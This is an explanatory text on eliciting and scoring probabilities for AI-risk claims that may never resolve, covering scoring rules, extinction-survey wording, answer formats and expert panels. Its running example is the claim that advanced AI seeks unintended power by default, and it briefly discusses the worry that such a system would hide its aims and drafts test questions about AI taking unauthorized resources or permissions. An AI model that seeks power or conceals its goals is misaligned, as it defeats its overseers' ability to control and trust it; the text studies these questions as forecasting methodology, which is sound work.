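# Eliciting probabilities for claims about AI risk that may never resolve

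## Why some claims about AI risk cannot be scored

Probability elicitation means asking people to state their credence in a claim, which is a number for how likely they think it is to be true. Meteorologists have long stated credences about tomorrow's weather, which can soon be checked. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI ask for credences about events that may be generations away, and about general propositions that no single event would settle.

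Much AI safety work relies on two claims that can represent many others. The first is "AI causes human extinction by 2100". In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues focused on this outcome in interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-run questions. The second claim, the running example from here on, is "advanced AI systems will by default seek power their developers did not intend". It is a conceptual claim, meaning that it describes how things work in general and no agreed event would show it true or false. Nobody can score a forecast of either claim in the ordinary way, though for different reasons.

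### How scoring works

A question resolves when it gets an answer that forecasts can be checked against. A single resolved question reveals little about a forecaster, since one wet day does not refute someone who gave rain a 10% chance. Many resolved questions can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events she rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time, events she rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Prediction markets can be checked the same way, because people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price of a contract is roughly the event's probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) estimates that a political contract trading at 70 cents a week before resolution implies a probability of about 83%, after correcting for the market's past errors. Such a correction requires a record of resolved questions.

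Calibration is a weak test by itself. Someone who forecasts the long-run average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated but useless. Forecasting contests therefore use a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and its outcome into a reward or penalty, but some rules encourage exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster's reward is the probability she gave to whatever happened. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports these probabilities, she expects a reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she expects 0.70.

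A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because stating one's true credence gives the best expected result. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly, and to McCarthy, who first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. Write S(p, q) for the penalty that someone who believes q expects from reporting p. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for every p, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q.

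Brier's rule sets the penalty at (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes 10% and reports it receives a penalty of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not.

| Report | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 0.00 = 0.10 |
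| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.10 |

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, her expected penalty under the quadratic rule is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term reflects her own uncertainty and doesn't depend on her report, while the second is the added penalty for misreporting. Because the second term is a square, it is tiny when both probabilities are small. Someone who believes one in a thousand and reports zero adds only a millionth to her expected penalty. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore prefer the logarithmic rule for questions about threats to humanity's survival. Its penalty is −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite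 penalty.

Both rules need the value of y, but a forecaster does not have to be sure that anyone will ever look it up. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that when a proper score is multiplied by any non-zero chance of being scored, the honest report still has the best expected score. A sponsor could ask about the replicability of ten studies and still reward honesty, provided somebody might replicate one of them. This holds only if the payment is worth having when it comes and the chance of being scored does not depend on the answer. Claims about AI risk often fail one of these conditions, and some have no y at all.

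### The outcome lies too far off

Suppose a sponsor promises to deduct $1,000 times the Brier penalty from a forecaster's fee. Someone who believes 10% but reports 20% expects to lose $10 more than if they had reported 10%. If the deduction happens in 2100, that $10 is worth about 27 cents in 2026 at a discount rate of 5% a year, and the forecaster will probably be dead by then. Lehmann treats long-term forecasts as unverifiable for this reason, even though the outcomes are observable in principle. Reputation does not obviously supply the missing incentive, since it also depends on the outcome being known. Forecasters also learn little when feedback is so delayed. Karger and colleagues report that people whose feedback arrives late tend to make bolder forecasts driven by their favorite theories.

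Prediction market prices can misrepresent what traders believe when a question takes a long time to resolve. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, imagines a trader who sees a contract at $0.50 and thinks the true probability is 0.60. She expects to make $0.10, a 20% return, whether the market resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the same money in a diversified portfolio might earn 50% or more. So she doesn't trade, and the price doesn't reflect what she knows. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a case from the trading platform Polymarket, where the "No" side of "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" traded for months at around $0.96. Even a trader who was certain of "No" could reasonably have declined to lock up her money for most of a year to earn 4.2%, so the price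 did not necessarily mean that traders saw a 4% chance of "Yes".

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that prices were reasonably well calibrated close to resolution but significantly biased further out, with likely events priced too low and unlikely ones too high. Long before resolution, a market may therefore overstate a small probability of catastrophe.

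Paying interest on open positions helps. Kalshi, another large platform, began doing so in October 2024, and Polymarket in September 2025. Few long-running markets have resolved since, so Maresca simulated the policy with language models as traders and found that interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost when the horizon grew from four days to two years. Without interest, the simulated loss was only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen found in real markets. The result is promising for questions a few years out, but interest would help much less with questions about 2100, because it compensates traders for waiting and many of them would die before they could collect.

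### The outcome destroys the payment

Honest forecasts of extinction are hard to elicit even over short periods, because no one can be rewarded for accuracy if extinction happens. Lehmann describes a manager who asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, with payment for accuracy after the quarter ends. If the firm goes bankrupt, the employee won't be paid. Her forecast affects her pay only if the firm survives, and in that case a forecast of zero earns the most, so she should report zero whatever she believes.

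When both outcomes are scored, someone with credence q in human extinction who reports p expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². If only survivors face a score, the first term drops out and leaves (1 − q)p², which is smallest at p = 0 for any q below 1. The score is then no longer proper, because forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting zero even if they believe the risk is higher. Resolving the question by next quarter or paying forecasters a generous fee does not fix this. A market does not help either, because a contract that pays $1 if humans go extinct is worthless to its owner when it pays.

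Lehmann applies the same reasoning to a pandemic that causes a major catastrophe, where experts "will find the prospect of post-catastrophe payments not engaging". Many studies ask about the death of more than 10% of humanity, which most forecasters would survive, though they might care less about being paid. If a catastrophe would halve the payment's value to a forecaster who believes the risk is 10%, she does best by reporting about 5%. The bias can therefore be serious even when the payment keeps some of its value, and it always lowers the reported risk.

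"AI causes human extinction by 2100" is hard to score because the deadline is decades away and nobody would be left to record a yes. It is otherwise a fairly ordinary forecasting question, which resolves to no if people are still alive in 2101.

### The condition never comes about

Many questions about AI risk take the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The forecasting website Metaculus has hosted such questions in pairs since 2023. Its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains the scoring with an example. Users gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it did not. If Bing does not reach 5%, Metaculus scores the second forecast and ignores the first.

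Some prominent forecasts about AI will also be impossible to score because they depend on conditions that won't be met. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which over a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put this at 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The interesting result is the fivefold gap between the forecasts, which can't be checked against outcomes because at most one of the scenarios can happen.

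An unmet condition weakens a forecaster's incentive to be honest less than extinction does. If she cannot influence which condition comes about, and her payment is worth the same either way, she still has some chance of being scored, and by Lehmann's argument a non-zero chance is enough to preserve the incentive. But if the condition is not met, nobody can check her forecast. This matters most for policy, where Karger and colleagues want forecasters to estimate what a measure would achieve if governments adopted it at once. They concede that such claims can never be resolved objectively, since governments will not adopt every measure at once and nobody observes the effects of the decision not taken. Even when a condition is met, the outcome may mislead. They note that a carbon tax could work well and still look useless if politicians pass it only once Florida is under water.

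In the running example, "by default" can naturally be read as the condition "if developers take no special steps to prevent it". Developers do take such steps, so the situation that would most directly test the claim may never occur.

### The claim has no agreed test

Even if such a world existed and someone could watch it, people would still disagree about what to look for. The usual argument for the running example is that power helps with almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that often go by that name. The weakest is that certain things, including power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them to a degree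 that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. He thinks leading arguments fail to establish the strongest claim. A respondent could put 95% on the weakest claim and 2% on the strongest, and a survey that asked about "power-seeking" would record her probability for whichever one she had in mind.

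Defining the terms more exactly turns one question into several. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) models an agent with randomly chosen goals that must pick between two positions, each offering a set of possible strategies and so a range of probability distributions over outcomes. Under one definition, a position has more power if it offers everything the other does and something more. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely than not to choose power, but not certain to. If the larger range must also extend past the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might allow, the agent chooses power with probability 1. A looser definition compares only how wide the ranges are, ignoring which outcomes the agent can bring about. The agent is then at least as likely to choose power as to decline it, but not necessarily more likely. The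 stronger results may also follow too easily from how power is defined. Gallow, a philosopher whom Tarsney quotes, complains that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology.

Experiments on real systems do not settle the matter either, because the two sides interpret them differently. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as some evidence that capable systems will not pursue a badly specified goal whatever the consequences. He also reports the standard worry that a system intent on disempowering humanity would have every reason to hide that aim, in which case the refusal is weak evidence. Until both sides agree in advance on an observation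 that would count against their view, a forecast of the running example cannot be scored.

### Why people ask for numbers anyway

The line between scorable and unscorable claims is blurry. *Long list of AI questions*, a catalog prepared for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, marks some questions as fit for a forecasting tournament and others as unresolvable with reasonable effort. It calls the boundary "fairly arbitrary" because some platforms require rigorous wording and others accept almost anything. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, find the same difficulty outside AI, where people have to act on a best guess about the effects of public policy, the distant economic future or whether a post is misinformation.

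Stating a probability at least makes a guess explicit. Two researchers can agree that dangerous power-seeking is "likely" and then discover that one means 55% and the other 95%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give a similar reason for their survey in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, arguing that public debate about AI is full of bold claims but rarely produces precise forecasts that could turn out false. Karger and colleagues also argue that protecting institutions against every extreme risk would cost a great deal, so somebody must set priorities, which requires estimating probabilities. Halving a risk of one in a thousand does a hundred times as much good as halving an equally bad risk of one in a hundred thousand. A funder who divides a budget between the two without stating either probability still acts as if the probabilities stood in some proportion.

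Eliciting credences in such a claim starts with wording the question and choosing an answer scale, then deciding whom to ask. It often helps to break the claim into steps and let the respondents argue about them. Without an outcome, rewarding honesty requires a substitute such as peer prediction, which scores a person's answer against other people's answers. Proxy questions, which resolve soon and bear on the distant claim, allow a partial check against events. The separate answers then have to be combined into one figure. The remaining questions are how accurate such figures have been and whether they should influence the allocation of money and research effort. Some critics say they should not.

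## Wording the question and the answer scale

Turning a claim about AI risk into a question requires specifying what would count as a yes, by what date, and who would decide. Researchers have defined even extinction in very different ways, though everyone knows roughly what it means, and the answers change with the definition.

### Where catastrophe begins

McCaslin and colleagues required the human population to fall below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause (one that leads to the outcome fairly directly). The Forecasting Research Institute used a wider definition in its 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk worked through each other's arguments. Participants gave credences in an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, while LEAP set a far lower threshold.

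| Study | What has to happen | Survivors, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Population falls below 5,000, with AI a proximate cause | Fewer than 5,000 |
| 2023 adversarial collaboration | Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | None, or however many live through the collapse |
| LEAP | More than 10% of people die within five years in an AI-related catastrophe | Up to 7.2 billion |

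The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) shows how much the threshold in a question matters. Its 89 superforecasters and 80 experts gave separate probabilities for human extinction and for a lesser catastrophe, the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1% and the lesser catastrophe at 9%. The median domain expert, chosen for knowledge of the subject and not for a forecasting record, put them at 6% and 20%. The experts' figure was six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice as high for the lesser catastrophe.

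Respondents may not take an extinction threshold literally. The XPT set the threshold for extinction at 5,000 survivors, which means a loss of 99.99994% of today's population. Vasco Grilo, in a comment on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, guesses that many forecasters were picturing a loss of 99% to 99.99%. Even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 people alive, 160 times the threshold. He suggests asking about several thresholds in between, which would show whether credences fall as steeply as they should as the threshold gets stricter.

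The deadline can matter as much as the threshold. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration put 0.1% on the narrow outcome by 2100 but 30% on a broader set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years. The broader set included cases where AI halves the population and greatly lowers human wellbeing. Since the outcome and the deadline both changed, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the difference.

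Respondents may also disagree about what it takes for AI to be the cause of a catastrophe. If a general starts a nuclear war after an AI system misreads a satellite image, some people would call that an AI catastrophe and others a nuclear one. The Forecasting Research Institute found this disagreement in the written reasoning of LEAP's 2026 panelists. Those who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI thought it was becoming "entangled with every catastrophic pathway", while others regarded the main non-AI dangers as separate. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Some of the spread around those figures must come from differences in what experts count as caused by AI, rather than in what they expect to happen.

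The definition also needs a rule for whether ordinary deaths count toward the 10%. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 300 million, nearly 4% of humanity, die in any five-year period. If they count, they alone make up more than a third of the threshold. None of these definitions includes a world where everyone lives on in good health but AI systems make all the important decisions and nobody can overrule them, though many people who worry about power-seeking AI have that outcome in mind.

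Even precise wording can exclude an event that most readers would expect it to include. LEAP's panelists gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

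### Three versions of the power-seeking claim

The running example, "advanced AI systems will by default seek power their developers did not intend", has no threshold to adjust. Someone who wants to score forecasts of it has to replace it with something narrower. Here is one attempt:

*By the end of 2030, will an independent evaluator report that a publicly released AI system, outside any test, obtained money, computing power or account access that its developer had not authorized?*

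This wording specifies a date and a judge, but it leaves out the idea of a tendency. A single incident among billions of uses would be enough for a yes, and a no might mean only that the system hid what it did. The wording also leaves out "by default", because developers will have trained any released system not to do such things. The adversarial collaboration used a related question, about whether a body such as METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, would conclude that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. That question is about ability, which tells you little about whether the models would do these things.

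A second version tries to keep "by default":

*If a leading laboratory trains a model as capable as its best public one, but leaves out all training meant to curb power-seeking, will the model take permissions it does not need in more than half of 1,000 simulated office tasks?*

This wording restores the tendency, but it narrows "power" to unneeded permissions and "advanced" to whatever systems exist at the time. The laboratory may never run the experiment, and if it does, the model may behave differently because it recognizes a simulation. The cutoff of one half is also arbitrary, since a system that took unneeded permissions in 5% of tasks could still be dangerous.

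The last version keeps the claim's own words:

*In 2035, will at least two-thirds of a named panel of researchers agree that advanced AI systems seek unintended power by default?*

Having a panel of researchers judge the claim also keeps all the ambiguity, and it makes the forecast about what the researchers will believe. Someone could be sure that the claim is true and still answer 20% because she expects the panel to miss the evidence or to read "by default" differently.

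Presenting the original claim alongside all three versions is more informative than picking one, and it would be a mistake to report the result for one version as a credence in the original. A respondent who gives 90% to the first version and 10% to the second probably expects occasional incidents but no general tendency, which a single number for "power-seeking" would not show.

### Predicting the panel

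LEAP's researchers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of that year, choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The report on the results, published in November 2025, gave the average answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, although the question had asked about percentages of panelists, not the probability of each scenario.

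Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, points out that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. If a model of the 2020 US election predicts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, but it won't be 55%. Bouchard also imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so a respondent who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might reasonably answer 100%.

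Bouchard credits the blogger titotal with persuading the institute that this was an error. The objection was that the report had run together three quantities: the probability that progress will be rapid, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it. Some arithmetic shows how far apart the first and last can be. Let q be a respondent's credence in rapid progress, a the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and b the share she expects to choose it if not. The share she expects overall is

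qa + (1 − q)b.

If q is 10%, a is 80% and b is 15%, she expects 0.08 + 0.135, or 21.5%. That is her best answer under a squared-error penalty, and it is more than double her credence. If the penalty is the absolute error, her best answer is 15%. The squared-error answer can equal q for other values of a and b, but it equals q for every value of q only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. A respondent in a hurry may have given her own credence instead, so nobody can work backward from the 23% to a credence.

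By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and its public summary, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, had defended the format in a reply to Bouchard. He argued that a panel's verdict lets the researchers score forecasts and reward accuracy on a question that otherwise has no clear answer. That is a good reason to ask about the panel, but not to leave out the direct question, which adds one line to the form and yields the number most readers thought they were getting.

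Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Bouchard thought that respondents, given no slower scenario, might come to regard that much progress as the minimum. Murphy replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Finding out whether the scenarios pulled the answers upward would require giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question. Such effects can be large. Bouchard notes that in surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the median forecast by 69 years.

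### What "if" means

LEAP's later risk questions used the same kind of scenarios as conditions, which respondents can interpret in different ways. One example is the question "If governments pass strict AI safety laws by 2030, how likely is an AI catastrophe by 2100?" One respondent imagines today's world with only the laws added, and her probability goes down. Another asks what he would conclude on learning that the laws had passed. He thinks governments would probably act only after a frightening accident, so his probability goes up. They may disagree only because they interpret "if" differently.

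Statisticians write P(catastrophe | laws) for the credence someone would have after learning of the event, and P(catastrophe | do(laws)) for the credence under a change that leaves everything else equal. The two can differ widely. Suppose a respondent thinks that the speed of AI progress makes no difference to safety, and that the only real danger is a race between governments. She gives a race a 50% chance. If there is a race, she thinks rapid progress has an 80% chance and catastrophe a 10% chance. If there isn't, she puts these at 20% and 2%. Learning that progress is rapid would make her 80% confident that there is a race, so her credence in catastrophe would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. Learning that progress is slow would make it 3.6%. But she thinks that speeding AI up or slowing it down, with nothing else changed, would leave the risk at 6%.

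The Forecasting Research Institute describes its scenario questions as a way to "partially identify the additional risk posed by rapid near-term AI progress". The identification is only partial because the fivefold gap between the slow and rapid scenarios may reflect harm that respondents expect from speed itself, or other conditions they would infer from rapid progress, such as weak regulation. The panelists' written reasons give some support to the first explanation, since both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt.

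The right reading depends on how the answer will be used. A funder who wants to know whether slowing AI would help needs the "all else equal" answer. Someone who wants to know how to update on news that the condition holds needs the answer that includes what the condition implies about the rest of the world. Ordinary scoring also rewards this second answer, because forecasts are scored in a world where the condition arose from its actual causes. Question writers can make the "all else equal" reading vivid by asking respondents to imagine that a lottery decided whether the condition would hold.

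### Percentages or odds

The format of the answer can matter more than the wording of the question. Alongside the XPT, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, recruited through the online platform Prolific, about the same risks. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger recalls in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris that he wondered whether the tournament had been worth the effort.

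The researchers then surveyed the same group again with a different form. It listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents gave each risk as "1-in-X" by filling in X. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

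| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The answers differ by nearly six orders of magnitude. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of people who are uncertain to drift toward a number they have just seen. The lightning and newborn examples may have pulled the answers down, but asking for a percentage may equally have pulled them up, because people seldom see percentages below 1 in daily life. Either way, at least one set of answers must be wrong by a huge factor.

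The form introduced odds and examples together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested giving some people the rare events as percentages, and others a "1 in X" form with more common examples, such as a die landing on five. The institute tried something similar. When the researchers removed the lowest-probability examples, Karger says, several respondents chose the lowest number still on the list. Those respondents apparently meant "as unlikely as anything here" and would have chosen a smaller number if the list had included one.

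People do the same with percentages. Karger paraphrases an exchange in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, so not zero, maybe 15%. titotal illustrates a related habit with an imaginary friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years a 5% chance, because anything lower would feel arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Anyone who treats ignorance as a reason to give every unlikely event at least a 5% chance will overestimate nearly all of them.

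None of this proves that reference examples do harm, and one helped during the interview. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that he gave as the answer. The example helped because deaths by lightning and deaths by stings are similar events with known rates, whereas extinction by AI has no similar event with a known rate.

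An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, defended the XPT's headline figures. The employee thought its participants were less suggestible than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. In the critic's example, asking for odds lowers superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four. The median probability of extinction from AI would then fall from 0.38% to about 4 in a million among superforecasters and from 3% to about 3 in a million among experts, and the famous disagreement between the two groups would vanish. As of September 2024 the institute had not run the experiment on either group. LEAP's experts are willing to use small numbers, since their median for an AI catastrophe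 by 2030 under slow progress was 0.08%. It is unknown whether they would still give 10% for 2100 under rapid progress if the answer format were different.

Progress on this will probably come from studying events with known frequencies. Morris reports plans to test whether skilled forecasters can rank tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they judge them accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the answer. People tend to ignore a very unlikely event until someone asks about it, and then overestimate its probability. Karger described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking about low probabilities were producing more accurate answers than others, though the data came from only a few hundred people and Karger did not know if the result would hold. He also suggested working up to the hard cases, for example by asking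 about deaths from lightning in 50 years' time, where the base rate is less useful but still helps.

Until those results exist, a stepwise scale is a sensible compromise. Stan Pinsent, another commenter on Morris, suggests first asking whether the risk lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrowing the range. This gives small numbers as much room on the page as large ones without mentioning lightning. Where the steps stop could still influence people who pick the lowest one.

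### Zeros and contradictions

A handful of the XPT's superforecasters gave extinction questions a probability of exactly zero. Taken literally, this means no evidence could ever change their minds, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Few of them can have meant that. Some had probably rounded down, as someone who believes 1 in 300 must do on a form that accepts only whole percentages. The remedy is to ask a follow-up question: "Do you mean impossible, or just less than some number? If so, what number?" Replacing a few zeros with small numbers doesn't affect the median, but the choice of numbers does affect the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude. If one of ten respondents says zero, recording it as one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million makes the group's geometric mean about eight times smaller.

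Other answers contradict each other. One XPT participant recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Likewise, extinction cannot be more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and catastrophe from AI cannot be more likely than catastrophe from any cause. An overall probability also cannot exceed the highest conditional one if the conditions cover every case, so a respondent who says 2% if progress is slow, 5% if moderate and 10% if rapid cannot consistently say 15% overall if those are the only three possibilities.

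These checks apply to individuals and can mislead when applied to medians. Suppose three people each estimate the risk from AI and the risk from all other causes. The first answers 5% for AI and 0% for other causes, the second answers the reverse, and the third answers 0% for both. The median is 0% for AI and 0% for other causes but 5% for the total, even though each person's estimates add up correctly.

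Pinsent suggests showing respondents what their answers imply and letting them revise. For example, someone who puts extinction from biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% would see that she has attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, which may well surprise her. If researchers discarded her answers instead, they would lose whatever she knows, and if they corrected them without asking her, they would have to guess which of the two she believes.

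### Listing the ways it could happen

Some inconsistencies come from the way the question divides up the outcome. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in 1994 that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Their support theory says that each description has a degree of support s, which reflects how much evidence comes to mind, and that people judge the probability of A as against B to be s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). If A consists of two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, then

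s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂),

because naming the cases brings to mind evidence that the general label did not. In one of their experiments, students put the probability that a death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

A survey that asks about "catastrophe caused by AI" will probably get a lower figure than one that asks separately about AI-designed pathogens, autonomous weapons, failing infrastructure and systems that escape control, then adds up the answers. The longer list may correct an oversight, if respondents had forgotten about pathogens, but it may also inflate the total. Someone who regards 1% as the smallest reasonable answer will give six far-fetched routes a combined 6%, even if she thinks the risk is much lower. Asking her for the total first, then the parts, and then letting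 her reconcile them shows which of these has happened.

### A range before a best guess

People who give a best guess first can anchor on it, and they tend to give narrower ranges than people who start from the extremes. An interviewer who wants the range to reflect a person's uncertainty should therefore ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess.

Asking for a range works well for a quantity, such as the number of jobs AI will displace, because the true number will eventually fall inside or outside the range. A range such as "1% to 10%" for the probability of a one-off event can't be checked this way, because the event either happens or doesn't. The interviewer therefore has to explain what the range means. One workable definition is "the probabilities you might give after another month of study".

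Respondents who give a range still need to give a best guess afterward. If the range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, the ordinary midpoint is about 5%, while the midpoint in orders of magnitude is about 0.3%. An analyst left to choose between them could change the estimate by a factor of 16.

### A checklist

- Put the threshold, the deadline, AI's causal role and the judge into the question, and rule on some borderline cases before anyone answers.
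- Ask about more than one threshold if the headline figure will say "catastrophe".
- Keep a conceptual claim in its original words next to any checkable substitute, and report the answers separately.
- State whether "if" means "all else equal" or "once you learn this".
- Ask for a respondent's own credence before asking what other people will say.
- Give random halves of the sample different answer scales, so that readers can see how much the scale contributes.
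- Follow up on zeros, and show people their contradictions while they can still revise.
- Publish the exact question and the answer form with every figure.

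## Choosing whom to ask

Different people can give very different answers to the same question. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. They told respondents to assume that machines would one day do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, then asked how likely each of five long-run outcomes for humanity would be. The average probability given to the worst outcome, an existential catastrophe, was 6% among Greek AI researchers and 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can.

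Later surveys differ just as widely. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their answers to three wordings of a question about the risk of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each wording went to a random part of the sample. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed the people they had invited. LEAP's ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

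| Respondents | How the organizers found them | Answers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists of AI, 2012 | Attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | Existential catastrophe, assuming machines that can do most jobs | – | 18% |
| AGI researchers, 2012 | Attended AGI conferences | 72 | Same | – | 24% |
| Greek AI researchers, 2013 | Belonged to a professional association | 26 | Same | – | 6% |
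| Most-cited AI authors, 2013 | Citation ranking | 29 | Same | – | 8% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Published at one of six leading venues | 1,321 | "Future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Same | 661 | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Same | 655 | "Future AI advances" cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
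| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Invited to the summit | 59 | "Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | 25% | 34% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Standing panel | 277 in an earlier wave | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% | – |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Same | Same | Same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | – |

Only the first four rows show different groups answering the same question. Müller and Bostrom's overall average was 18%, but it depended heavily on who replied. Participants in the AGI conferences received 20% of the invitations and gave 42% of the answers. If each group counted in proportion to the number of people invited, the average would fall to about 12%.

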